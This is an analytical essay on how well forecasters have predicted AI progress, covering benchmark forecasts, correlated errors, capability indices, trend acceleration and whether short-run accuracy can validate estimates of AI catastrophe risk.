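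The direction of error may have changed too. Prieto cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions, which found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. In the tournament, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks. Someone who had adjusted for the first result would have lowered her benchmark forecasts shortly before scores rose sharply.

### The LEAP panel's forecasts for 2026

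Some of the LEAP panel's forecasts for 2026 already look too low. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, far above the median expert's forecast of 14% for 2026. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*, the median expert forecast 33% for the end of 2030, so GPT-5.2 reached that level very soon after experts predicted it would take five years.

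A reader objected that the jump in scores made AI's improvement look bigger than it was. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had each solved one of the 15 problems, so the record was about 7%. But between them they had solved three, and GPT-5.2 solved five, only two more than the earlier models together.

That is a fair point about AI, but it doesn't excuse the forecast, which was for the best score by a single system. A forecaster who knew that AI had already solved three of the problems could have expected one model to solve all three soon, which would give a score of 20%.

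With so few problems, luck also matters. A model with a 14% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time. If ten such models took the test and their results were independent, at least one would do so about 39% of the time. The true figure is probably lower because real models tend to fail on the same problems, but a forecast of the record score should still allow for one model getting lucky.

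The panel's next relevant forecast was about METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete 80% of the time. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart at 3.1 hours.

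The experts can still be right if progress nearly stops, since the question is about the end of the year. But their forecast was low even without the Mythos result. It implies that the horizon doubles about every seven months, while the AI Futures Project's latest estimates are 4 to 4.5 months. Starting from 1.5 hours, those estimates give a horizon of 5.5 to 6.4 hours by the end of December, and even the project's old estimate gives 4.3 hours.

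Superforecasters, at least, no longer expected slower progress than experts did. Their median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Together, the experts' two medians imply that the horizon would take more than two years to double after 2026.

### A scenario that ran ahead of events

The *AI 2027* scenario of April 2025 mostly missed in the other direction, by predicting faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that, as of February 2026, progress on their numerical predictions was about 65% as fast overall as in the scenario. They judged most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 to be on pace, such as its account of AI agents that were impressive in theory but unreliable in practice.

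Slow progress on SWE-bench Verified surprised the forecasters most clearly. Their scenario predicted that the best score would rise 13 points by mid-2025, from 72% to 85%, but it rose only 2.5 points. OpenAI's valuation also grew more slowly than predicted. In the scenario, a company reached a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication, but OpenAI didn't reach it until October. OpenAI's annualized revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

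Some of the grades depend on how Lifland and Kokotajlo chose to measure progress. METR's 80% time horizon advanced at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of their April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on their published graph, which contained an error. Their forecast therefore looks almost perfect when judged by the model run, but too fast when judged by the graph. Uplift in AI research was behind the pace they predicted mainly because they had since lowered their estimate of uplift at the start of 2025.

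The result also depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the grades. Averages over categories of prediction gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered these figures less informative. They published a spreadsheet of the predictions and outcomes, so others can check the grading. In July 2026, they added that newer data pointed to about 75%.

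These ten percentage points can move the scenario's dates by several months. In *AI 2027*, AI takes over programming and then becomes superintelligent during 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the same events would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, they would run from August 2027 to December 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so in February they gave a later range of mid-2028 to mid-2030.

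The scenario was somewhat faster than the forecasters' own median expectations, so progress at 65% of its pace doesn't mean those expectations were a third too fast. Their errors changed direction within months, and by early 2026 the same group reported that AI programming had improved faster than it had expected.

### Todd's comparison

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, checked his own forecasts and other people's in October 2026. He concludes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. The table uses his figures, except for the LEAP medians on LiveCodeBench Pro and the time horizon.

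| Question | Other forecasters | Todd | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Mostly below Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 14% (LEAP experts) | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% horizon, end of 2026 | 3 to 3.5 hours (LEAP medians) | 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | Range included the result | 5.7% |
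| Annualized AI revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters, for OpenAI and Anthropic) | $225 billion (leading AI companies) | $100 billion by July 2026 (OpenAI and Anthropic) |

Most of the results agree with other sources. For example, Todd puts the FrontierMath record at 40% at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives 40.7%. His revenue figure is close to You and Bye's $105 billion for August. But his 53% for LiveCodeBench Pro is well above the institute's 33%. On a set of 15 problems, 53% would mean eight correct answers instead of five. He may be using another model's score or a different set of problems. The forecasts were too low by either figure.

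Todd's claim that almost everyone underestimated AI is too strong for 2025. According to the AI Futures Project's summary, AI Digest's respondents were about right on benchmarks that year. They had forecast a score of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025. Todd joined the panel seven months after the AI Digest survey closed and expected only 32% by the end of 2026, although he was more optimistic than most panellists. In this case, who made the forecast mattered more than how recent it was.

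He also reports that leaders of AI companies were the main group to expect too much, though only slightly. He suggests that whatever they said would happen in six months would take six to 18. This rule is easy to satisfy because it allows anything from an exactly right forecast to one where the event took three times as long. Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

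The largest errors may be in mathematics. The median AI researcher surveyed in December 2024 expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. In the summer of 2025, 277 experts answered questions about the same prize problems for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median chance of 60% that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the prize problems, Navier–Stokes, but Todd notes that confirming it could take several years, so until then this counts as a probable miss.

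### Did Todd get better?

Todd says he corrected two mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast more accurately afterwards. First, he hadn't known whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. Second, he had thought about benchmark gains in points rather than multiples. A score growing at a steady percentage rate takes as long to go from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%.

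That second lesson helps only near the bottom of the scale, because a score of 60% can't double. Forecasters can avoid this limit by using odds, the share of problems solved divided by the share not solved. The top FrontierMath score rose from 2% in late 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025, which multiplied the odds by about 34 in 13 months. Nine more months at that rate would have taken the score to 89%, close to the 94% that Todd reports for September 2026. This assumes the scores are comparable, and it is easier to choose the right scale after seeing the answer.

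The evidence that Todd improved is weaker than it appears from his account. The panel answered the LiveCodeBench Pro question in November and December 2025, about when he says he had corrected himself, yet his forecast of 23% was far too low. His forecast of 6 hours for METR's horizon looks much better, and in October he still considered it on track. But it has not resolved, and neither has his revenue forecast of $225 billion, which he thinks may turn out to be too high.

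### Intervals that can't all be right

Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, found a way to test for overconfidence before any results came in. In November 2024, his *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024) invited readers to answer questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. He asked for 90% confidence intervals, ranges that people were 90% sure would contain the answer.

One question asked forecasters for a range that they were 90% sure contained the share of other participants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. Anyone who was unsure could have answered 0–100%. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, reports that many of the ranges were instead so narrow, and so far apart, that no answer could fall inside more than half of them. For example, if three people answer 10–30%, 40–60% and 70–90%, at most one of them can be right, although each claims to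 be 90% sure.

Carlini found similar overconfidence across all 30 questions, among both people who expected AGI soon and people who thought AI was a fad. His test can't show who was overconfident, and some readers may have misunderstood what a 90% interval is. But his result doesn't depend on one surprising year, while low coverage on a single resolved question might.

Respondents to AI Digest's survey, which ran at about the same time, did much better, since about three-quarters of their 80% ranges contained the result. They forecast about one year ahead, while Carlini's readers forecast at least two. People may know roughly how much a benchmark can change in a year but not how quickly their uncertainty should grow after that.

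### What could explain a gain

The best evidence of improvement comes from comparing benchmark forecasts with a forecast of no change. On MATH and MMLU together, Hypermind's medians had a 21% smaller error than "no change" in 2021 and a 49% smaller error in 2022. On the four benchmarks with percentage scores in AI Digest's survey, the error was 75% smaller. But almost a year after that survey closed, LEAP's median expert had an error at most 28% smaller than "no change" on LiveCodeBench Pro.

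Differences among the respondents could explain both the rise and the fall. Most of AI Digest's respondents had some experience in AI, while Hypermind is a general forecasting site and many of LEAP's experts are economists or policy researchers.

The questions also differed in the best score at the time of the forecast, which may matter more. The next table sorts median forecasts by that score and gives the forecast rise as a percentage of the actual rise.

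| Benchmark and date of forecast | Record at the start | Forecast rise ÷ actual rise |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, late 2024, before o3's announcement | 2% | About 22% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard section, 2025 | 7% | At most 28% |
| MATH, 2021 | 7% | 13% |
| OSWorld, 2024–25 | 24.5% | 74% |
| Cybench, 2024–25 | 35% | 57% |
| MMLU, 2021 | 50% | 41% |
| MATH, 2022 | 50% | 72% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 2024–25 | 55% | 127% |
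| MMLU, 2022 | 67.5% | 26% |

In both 2021 and 2025, forecasters anticipated little of the rise when the record score was below 10%. They usually did better when the record was higher, although MMLU in 2022 is a clear exception. Nine forecasts are too few to establish a rule, and people remember benchmarks like MATH partly because the scores jumped. But on this evidence, some of the apparent gain in accuracy between 2021 and 2025 came from asking about benchmarks on which AI was already improving.

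Better trend data probably helped too. AI Digest told its respondents the current record on every benchmark, and most of those records had already begun to climb. Such data improves an extrapolated trend line as much as it improves a person's forecast, so accuracy gained this way may not reflect better judgment. Luck also contributed, at least to the nearly perfect median forecast for FrontierMath.

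### The same forecasters in more than one round

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that a repeated panel like LEAP may help separate real updating from noise and identify the experts who respond best to new evidence. The institute's comparison of 264 panellists can't show whether they improved, because it used a question about 2040, which can't be scored yet. But panellists also answered the LiveCodeBench Pro and time-horizon questions about five months apart, and GPT-5.2's result came between the two. The median forecasts for both questions look too low. To see whether anyone learned, the institute would have to compare the same individuals' forecasts on both questions after the second one resolves.

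One annual publication has graded its own predictions for much longer. State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) lists 59 predictions from its 2018 to 2024 editions, of which 31 were right, 8 partly right and 20 wrong. Counting each partly right prediction as half gives a score of 59%. Of the 2025 edition's ten predictions, two were right, five partly right and three wrong, or 45% by the same scoring. The drop could easily be luck, but the scores show no sign of improvement. The predictions came without probabilities, and most were deliberately about unusual events, so a lower score may also mean that the writers chose bolder predictions.

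Individual forecasters may have improved more than groups. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews calls the forecasts for 2025 that Cotra and Peter Wildeford made at the end of 2024 "very, very accurate". For Cotra, this would be a big improvement on her 2020 model, which badly underestimated algorithmic progress. But forecasting the next year is a different task from forecasting 2050, and Matthews already trusted both forecasters when he singled them out.

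AI Digest's survey for 2026 may provide the first good comparison. It closed on 25 January 2026, after respondents to the 2025 survey could see how they had done, and it again asks about benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion. Some returning respondents will have specific errors to correct. Jonas Vollmer of the AI Futures Project came 10th out of 413 in the 2025 survey but expected too much progress on SWE-bench Verified. His colleagues Thomas Larsen and Kokotajlo, who came 16th and 41st, expected too much progress on RE-Bench.

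## How many independent lessons the results contain

If one new model sets the record on ten benchmarks, ten forecasting questions may all resolve higher than people expected. A forecaster who guessed too low on all ten may have made only one mistake, which was to underestimate that model.

Results on different AI benchmarks often have the same cause. OpenAI's o3, for example, raised the reported records on both FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified. Google released Gemini 3 with a table in which the model led on 19 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. A new training method or more computing power can have an even wider effect, because several companies may benefit at about the same time. The Decoder reports that the lead on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven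 weeks. That suggests a year's records on dozens of benchmarks may come largely from a handful of models.

### The effective number of questions

Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether she generally expects too little progress, so she averages her errors over n questions. If the errors are independent and equally variable, the variance of the average is the variance of one error divided by n. If every pair of errors has a correlation of r, averaging helps less:

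Variance of average = variance of one error × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

For this purpose, her questions are worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones:

Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The values of r below are assumed. AI Digest's survey for 2025 had five benchmark questions. If r is 0.6, they are equivalent to 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5 independent questions. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 38 resolved questions by mid-2025. If r is 0.3, they are equivalent to 38 / 12.1, or about 3.1 independent questions. An r of 0.3 may be too high, because the tournament also covered subjects such as climate technology. If r is 0.1, the 38 questions are equivalent to about eight.

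Adding questions soon stops helping, because the effective number of independent questions can never exceed 1/r. With an r of 0.6, asking about 50 benchmarks instead of five raises it only from 1.5 to 1.6. Asking again the next year is more useful, if that year's surprises have different causes. At 1.5 independent questions a year, a forecaster would need about seven years to get ten.

She can learn faster how her errors differ between subjects. If she compares her errors on mathematics with her errors on computer use, whatever raised both scores equally cancels out. With an r of 0.6, the difference between two errors has 0.8 times the variance of a single error, rather than the 2 times it would have if they were independent. So she may discover that she is too optimistic about one subject relative to another long before she knows whether she is too pessimistic about AI overall.

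Correlated errors also make feedback on intervals misleading. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% intervals for ten questions a year. If her errors are independent, she should miss about one question each year. If they are extremely correlated, all ten results might fall inside her intervals for nine years and outside them in the tenth. She is perfectly calibrated over the decade, but for the first nine years her intervals look too wide. If she responds by narrowing them, she will be less prepared for the tenth year.

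Forecasters can't estimate r from a single year, because a surprise that shifts every result looks the same as a forecaster's bias. The median errors in AI Digest's survey ranged from seven points too high on SWE-bench Verified to 20 points too low on Cybench. No shared surprise outweighed everything else in 2025, but that may just have been a year without a large one.

### How the Capabilities Index is fitted

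The Capabilities Index depends on benchmark scores rising together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They give each AI model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a:

Predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. An algorithm looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. The data were 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible combinations. But enough models shared some benchmarks for the method to compare even models that had no benchmark in common.

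Epoch AI rescales the results for its index. GPT-4, with a capability of 125.8 index points, should score 23% on a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 135 points and a slope of 0.13, and GPT-5, with a capability of 150, should score 88%. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 report on moving the index to a Bayesian model, so newer values may differ.

Ho and colleagues say that one number can't fully describe a model's abilities. They assumed it could to see how well the simplest method worked. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, its predictions explained an average of 71% of the variation. The remaining errors had a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves interpreting images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

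### One ability or several

Other researchers have looked for a common factor without assuming there is only one. Many use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one component explained 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks.

Most estimates are lower. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024), one component explained the same share across eight Danish-language tests. The first component in Epoch AI's analysis explained only about half of the variation on benchmarks created since 2023.

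If every pair of benchmarks is equally correlated, the effective number of questions is 1 divided by the first component's share, which is (1 + (n − 1)r) / n. A share of 90% corresponds to about 1.1 independent questions, and a share of 50% to two.

Forecast errors are probably less correlated than scores, though, because forecasters already know that newer models tend to beat older ones on almost everything. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, but warns that the correlation is higher when the models come from a wide range of dates. Krakauer subtracted a straight-line trend from the scores on each benchmark, and the average correlation was still 0.71, with the first component explaining 77% of the variation. This is closer to what a forecaster needs, since it measures how far models exceeded or fell short of the trend on several tests at once. If forecast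 errors had the same correlation, five questions would be worth 1.3 independent ones. But Krakauer compared 19 models, not all of them record holders, so his figure is only a rough guide to errors in forecasting records.

The method used to calculate the highest shares may also have inflated them. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that principal component analysis treats all variation as shared, including errors caused by one benchmark's instructions or answer format. Factor analysis allows for errors specific to each benchmark, and it doesn't always support a single factor. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) found a general factor that explained 66% of the variation on 12 tests, but a model with only one factor fitted the data poorly. In *Revealing the structure of language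 model capabilities*, Burnell and colleagues (2023) needed three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

The common factor may also be getting weaker. In Krakauer's data, the first component's share of the variance across four benchmarks fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The average correlation fell from 0.90 to 0.43. But the later group contained only four models, and the share stayed above 90% when he analysed all the models together.

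Epoch AI found a second, borderline-significant component and nicknamed it "Claudiness" because the models that scored highest on it were all Claude models. These models were good at long tasks that use tools and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence about why scores rise together. In what it calls a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it raises every score. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and scores rise together only because customers want all of them.

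Either explanation would account for correlated benchmark scores, but they have different implications for forecasters. If the correlation is contingent, it could fall whenever companies start to specialise or run short of money for specialised training data.

### When the rate of progress changes

A trend can also change after forecasters have learned it correctly. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards.

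Suppose a forecaster in April 2024 knew the old rate exactly. GPT-4 Turbo held the record then, at 127.25. She would have expected a record of about 137.9 by the time GPT-5 came out 16 months later. Epoch AI puts GPT-5 at 150, a level she wouldn't have expected until early 2027, so she would have anticipated less than half of the rise. The table applies her expectation to the invented benchmark described earlier and to a harder one with the same slope.

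| | Expected from the old trend | Implied by GPT-5's index value |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities Index | 137.9 | 150 |
| Benchmark with difficulty 135 | 59% | 88% |
| Benchmark with difficulty 155 | 10% | 34% |

Her forecasts are 29 points too low on one benchmark and 24 on the other, but both errors come from using the old rate. If she had made 20 such forecasts with that rate, all of them would have been too low.

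METR's time horizon also began growing faster. Ho and colleagues report that its doubling time fell from about seven months to four in 2024. A one-hour horizon would grow to 3.3 hours in a year at the old rate and to eight hours at the new one. Epoch AI estimates a smaller acceleration of 40%, which would make the doubling time about five months and the horizon 5.3 hours after a year.

Such a change is hard to notice while it is happening. Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data and found that it could usually detect a doubling of the rate within two or three months. But it also falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average when the simulated rate had not changed. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that progress has recently sped up, and the method never misses a real acceleration. If the method detects an acceleration, her probability should rise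 only to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.38), or 23%. On the real data, the estimated speedup was a factor of 1.95, just below the threshold of 2 that Ho and colleagues had set for counting an acceleration.

Reacting quickly can cause errors too. In April 2025, the record was 146.8, about 19.5 points higher than a year earlier. A forecaster who extended that pace for seven months would have predicted about 158 for mid-November, when Gemini 3 Pro scored 154. Applying the old rate of 8 points a year to the same record would have given 151.5, which is closer. But Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Gemini 3 Pro is 151.5 to 158.4, so this result doesn't show which rate was better.

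It is unclear how general the acceleration was. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of it on the index, METR's time horizon and a combined measure of mathematics, but no sign of it on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which models get five attempts and no outside tools. Developers have recently put much of their effort into mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers. Progress may have sped up less elsewhere, though Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models.

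Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, makes a more basic objection. He compares the index to IQ, on which a rise from 85 to 100 needn't be the same improvement as a rise from 115 to 130. Progress in AI could likewise seem to speed up on one reasonable scale and stay steady on another. This weakens the claim that AI itself improved 90% faster. But forecasters who predicted scores that were too low were still wrong, and progress also sped up on METR's measure, which uses hours of human work.

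### Learning a rule or learning causes

A forecaster who has been through several rounds of forecasting may have learned little more than to extend the trend and widen her intervals. That can still be a useful skill. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a simple trend rule beat individual participants. Many people who explained their Cybench forecasts hadn't looked at the trend.

Applying the rule also takes judgment. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve, ranging from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a definite date, to early results and tested how well each predicted later ones. On the three measures where progress had sped up, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others. But several other curves did almost as well on any one measure, even though they could imply quite different futures.

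The rule can't be used to predict when the trend will change. A forecaster can widen her intervals to allow for a change, but she has little evidence of how much. The index goes back to December 2021 and showed one clear change of pace in its first four years. If such changes happen at random, one in four years is consistent with rates from less than one a century to more than one a year.

Someone who understands why a trend exists might do better. For AI revenue in 2025, extrapolating each company separately would have worked better than extrapolating the total. The same reasoning pointed to faster growth in 2026. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the total was by then growing at an annualized rate of eightfold, as Anthropic, which had been growing tenfold a year, became a larger part of it. But looking at each company would not have shown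 forecasters how long Anthropic could keep up that pace.

The causes of the 2024 acceleration are less clear. Epoch AI links it to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers to practice problems. But the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, five months after the estimated change in the index. The estimated date may be slightly wrong, or something else may have started the acceleration. A forecaster who attributes it entirely to reasoning models could be learning the wrong lesson.

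While a trend holds, someone who understands its causes and someone who just extends it will make similar forecasts, so most results can't show which of them knows more. Contest organisers could learn more by asking how one result would change a forecast of another. For example, they could ask how likely the FrontierMath record is to pass a certain score, and then how likely that would be if the OSWorld record rose by 20 points. Someone who believes a single ability underlies both scores should give a much higher answer to the second question, while someone who thinks companies have to pay for each improvement separately should change her answer less.

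## Whether short-run accuracy shows whose catastrophe estimates to trust

If people who forecast well over two or three years were also better at judging the risk of catastrophe from AI, we could give their estimates more weight now instead of waiting until 2100 to find out who was right. The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked about both near-term results and disasters by 2100 partly to test for this connection.

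### Accuracy and worry in the 2022 tournament

After 38 questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of various risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

A small study can easily miss a real correlation. With n people, a correlation has to reach about 1.96/√n to be significant at the 5% level. The threshold is about 0.15 for all 169 participants and 0.22 for the 80 superforecasters. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true correlation would have to be about 0.21 among all participants and 0.31 among superforecasters. These figures assume that everyone answered both kinds of question.

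Luck in the accuracy scores makes a correlation even harder to detect:

Observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of variation in scores that reflects skill)

If skill accounts for 30% of the variation, a true correlation of 0.35 between skill and worry would appear as 0.19. A study of 169 people would miss a correlation of that size about 30% of the time. The tournament is therefore good evidence against a strong link between skill and worry but weak evidence against a moderate one.

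The scores also combined very different subjects. On many of the 38 questions, a forecaster could score well by expecting little to happen. Someone with that habit would also give low estimates of catastrophe and do badly on questions about AI benchmarks. If forecasters who were more accurate on AI worried more, and those who were more accurate on other subjects worried less, the two relationships could cancel out in the combined scores.

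Experts did better than superforecasters on the AI questions and were also more worried about extinction from AI. This is only weak evidence in favour of the more worried group, because it compares just two groups, which differed in many other ways. The experts' higher expectations of technology also made them less accurate on climate. Comparing people within each group, using only their AI scores, would be more informative, but four questions, three of them about language models, are probably too few to do that well.

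Before most of the questions resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute used how well participants predicted other people's answers as a substitute for accuracy. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that those who did this best gave lower estimates of risk. But this may show only that the typical participant wasn't very worried, because people can easily predict the typical answer if they share it.

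The institute plans to repeat the comparison when the 2030 questions resolve. It can then check whether people who forecast well over eight years hold different views about catastrophe, and whether they are the same people who forecast well over two years.

### Early and late timelines in the AI Digest survey

Epoch AI used AI Digest's survey for 2025 to make a related comparison between respondents who expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030 and those who expected this later. On the benchmark questions, the early group averaged −0.014 and the late group averaged 0.059, where higher is better. Individual scores on the leaderboard ranged from about −6 to 2.

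The difference was not significant (p = 0.39). Calculating back from that p-value gives a likely range of −0.09 to 0.24 for the late group's true advantage. Both ends of that range are small compared with the differences between individuals, so the result is stronger evidence of a tie than the lack of significance alone.

The groups tied even though they made different forecasts. People with early timelines tended to expect higher benchmark scores, but in 2025 neither high nor low forecasts were consistently more accurate. In a year like 2022, when scores on both MATH and MMLU rose much faster than expected, the early group would probably have been more accurate.

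Two people can also agree about benchmarks but disagree about timelines. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. They disagree about how much a rising benchmark score reflects progress towards such AI, and no benchmark result could settle that disagreement.

The survey included a question about extremely bad outcomes, but in its analysis Epoch AI didn't compare respondents' accuracy by their answers. Three-quarters of respondents put the chance of such outcomes above 10%, so the less worried group would contain only about 100 people.

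### What a capability forecast leaves out

We can see why benchmark results say so little about catastrophe by splitting a catastrophe estimate into three factors:

Chance of catastrophe = chance of sufficiently capable AI × chance that such AI leads to serious harm × chance that people fail to stop the harm

The second factor is the chance of harm if capable AI exists, and the third is the chance of failing to stop that harm if it begins, so both are conditional. The following numbers are invented.

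| | Worried forecaster | Sceptic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable AI by 2100 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Serious harm, given capable AI | 0.3 | 0.02 | 15 |
| Failure to stop it | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 |
| Catastrophe | 0.108 | 0.0012 | 90 |

Suppose that after several years of surprising benchmark results, the sceptic decides she was wrong about capability and raises her 0.6 to 0.9. Her estimate of catastrophe rises to 0.0018. The worried forecaster's estimate was 90 times hers and is now 60 times hers. They now agree about capability, so further strong benchmark results can't bring them closer unless they affect the other two factors.

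If AI advances faster, people have less time to prepare, so the sceptic may decide that they are more likely to fail. If she also raises the probability of failure from 0.1 to 0.2, her estimate becomes 0.0036 and the ratio falls to 30. But she could also notice that AI is advancing quickly without causing much harm, and lower the middle factor. She can't tell from a benchmark score which of these changes to make.

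Results matter much more to someone whose scepticism is mostly about capability. If she had given capable AI a 3% chance and raised it to 90%, her estimate of catastrophe would be 30 times as high. In practice, the disagreement seems to be mostly about things other than capability. When the Forecasting Research Institute later brought sceptical and worried forecasters together, it expected the answer to one of the best short-term questions they found to narrow the gap between them, roughly 20 percentage points, by about one point.

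We can also use the three factors to estimate the correlation that the 2022 tournament should have found. Suppose beliefs about capability account for 9% of the variation in catastrophe estimates, measured on a logarithmic scale. The correlation between the two is then √0.09, or 0.3. If accuracy has a correlation of 0.5 with beliefs about capability, and is not connected to catastrophe estimates in any other way, its correlation with those estimates should be 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The tournament had only about an even chance of detecting a correlation of that size. A result near zero is therefore roughly what we should expect, even if the best forecasters did know more about where AI was going.

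A policymaker can trust a forecaster's judgment of capability without adopting her whole estimate. Suppose he weights the two forecasters equally by taking the geometric mean of their answers (the square root of their product) for each factor, which gives about a 1.1% chance of catastrophe. If the worried forecaster has a much better record on benchmarks, he could use her 0.9 for capability and keep the means for harm and failure, which would raise his estimate to 1.4%. Adopting all her numbers because of that record would raise it to 10.8%, and almost all of the increase would come from beliefs that nobody had tested.

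### Can anyone validate such a probability?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because nobody can validate them. Nobody agrees on which past events are similar enough to base a probability on, and there is no well-tested theory of AI catastrophe like the physics astronomers use to calculate an asteroid's path. The estimates therefore rest on forecasters' own judgment, and we have no record of them judging comparable events.

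Testing small probabilities would take a very long record. Suppose someone has given a 1% chance to each of many independent events, and none has happened. We would need about 300 such forecasts to reject her 1% as too high at the usual 5% level. For forecasts of 0.1%, we would need about 3,000.

Waiting to see whether AI causes a catastrophe doesn't help much either. If the worried forecaster's 10.8% is spread evenly over the 74 years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2100, her estimate implies a 98.5% chance of no catastrophe in the first ten years. The sceptic's implies 99.98%. Ten years without a catastrophe would multiply the odds that the sceptic is right by only about 1.015. A catastrophe would be strong evidence for the worried forecaster, but it might kill everyone who could use that evidence.

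Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, has defended giving probabilities to single events. An election happens only once, but a forecaster can predict hundreds of unrelated one-off events, and we can check her calibration across all of them. If she is well calibrated, we learn something useful when she gives the next event a 20% chance.

This is a good reply to anyone who says such a probability is meaningless, but it is less effective against Narayanan and Kapoor, who question whether we can trust the number. A forecaster's record on elections and wars supports her next forecast about either. To apply that record to extinction from AI, we have to assume she is about as good at judging extinction, and we can't check that from her record. She may also have been well calibrated at 20% but have made too few forecasts near 0.1% for anyone to check her calibration there.

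Another reply is that governments can't avoid making a judgment. A government that spends nothing on preventing an AI catastrophe is acting as if the risk were small or the spending useless. Writing down a rough probability and splitting it into parts at least lets others see and question that assumption. But this doesn't justify treating the difference between 1% and 2% as knowledge, and when reasonable people's estimates differ by a factor of 90, a policymaker can find one to support almost any budget.

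Karger and colleagues listed slow feedback and "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes" among the difficulties of forecasting existential risk. Whether short-run questions can be useful proxies depends partly on whether forecasting skill lasts over longer periods, and some evidence on this comes from another field.

### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and other well-educated forecasters which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and which would have their borders changed by secession or otherwise, over periods of up to 25 years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* after the last period ended in 2022. The researchers chose subjects that change slowly, to give long-range forecasting a fair chance of success.

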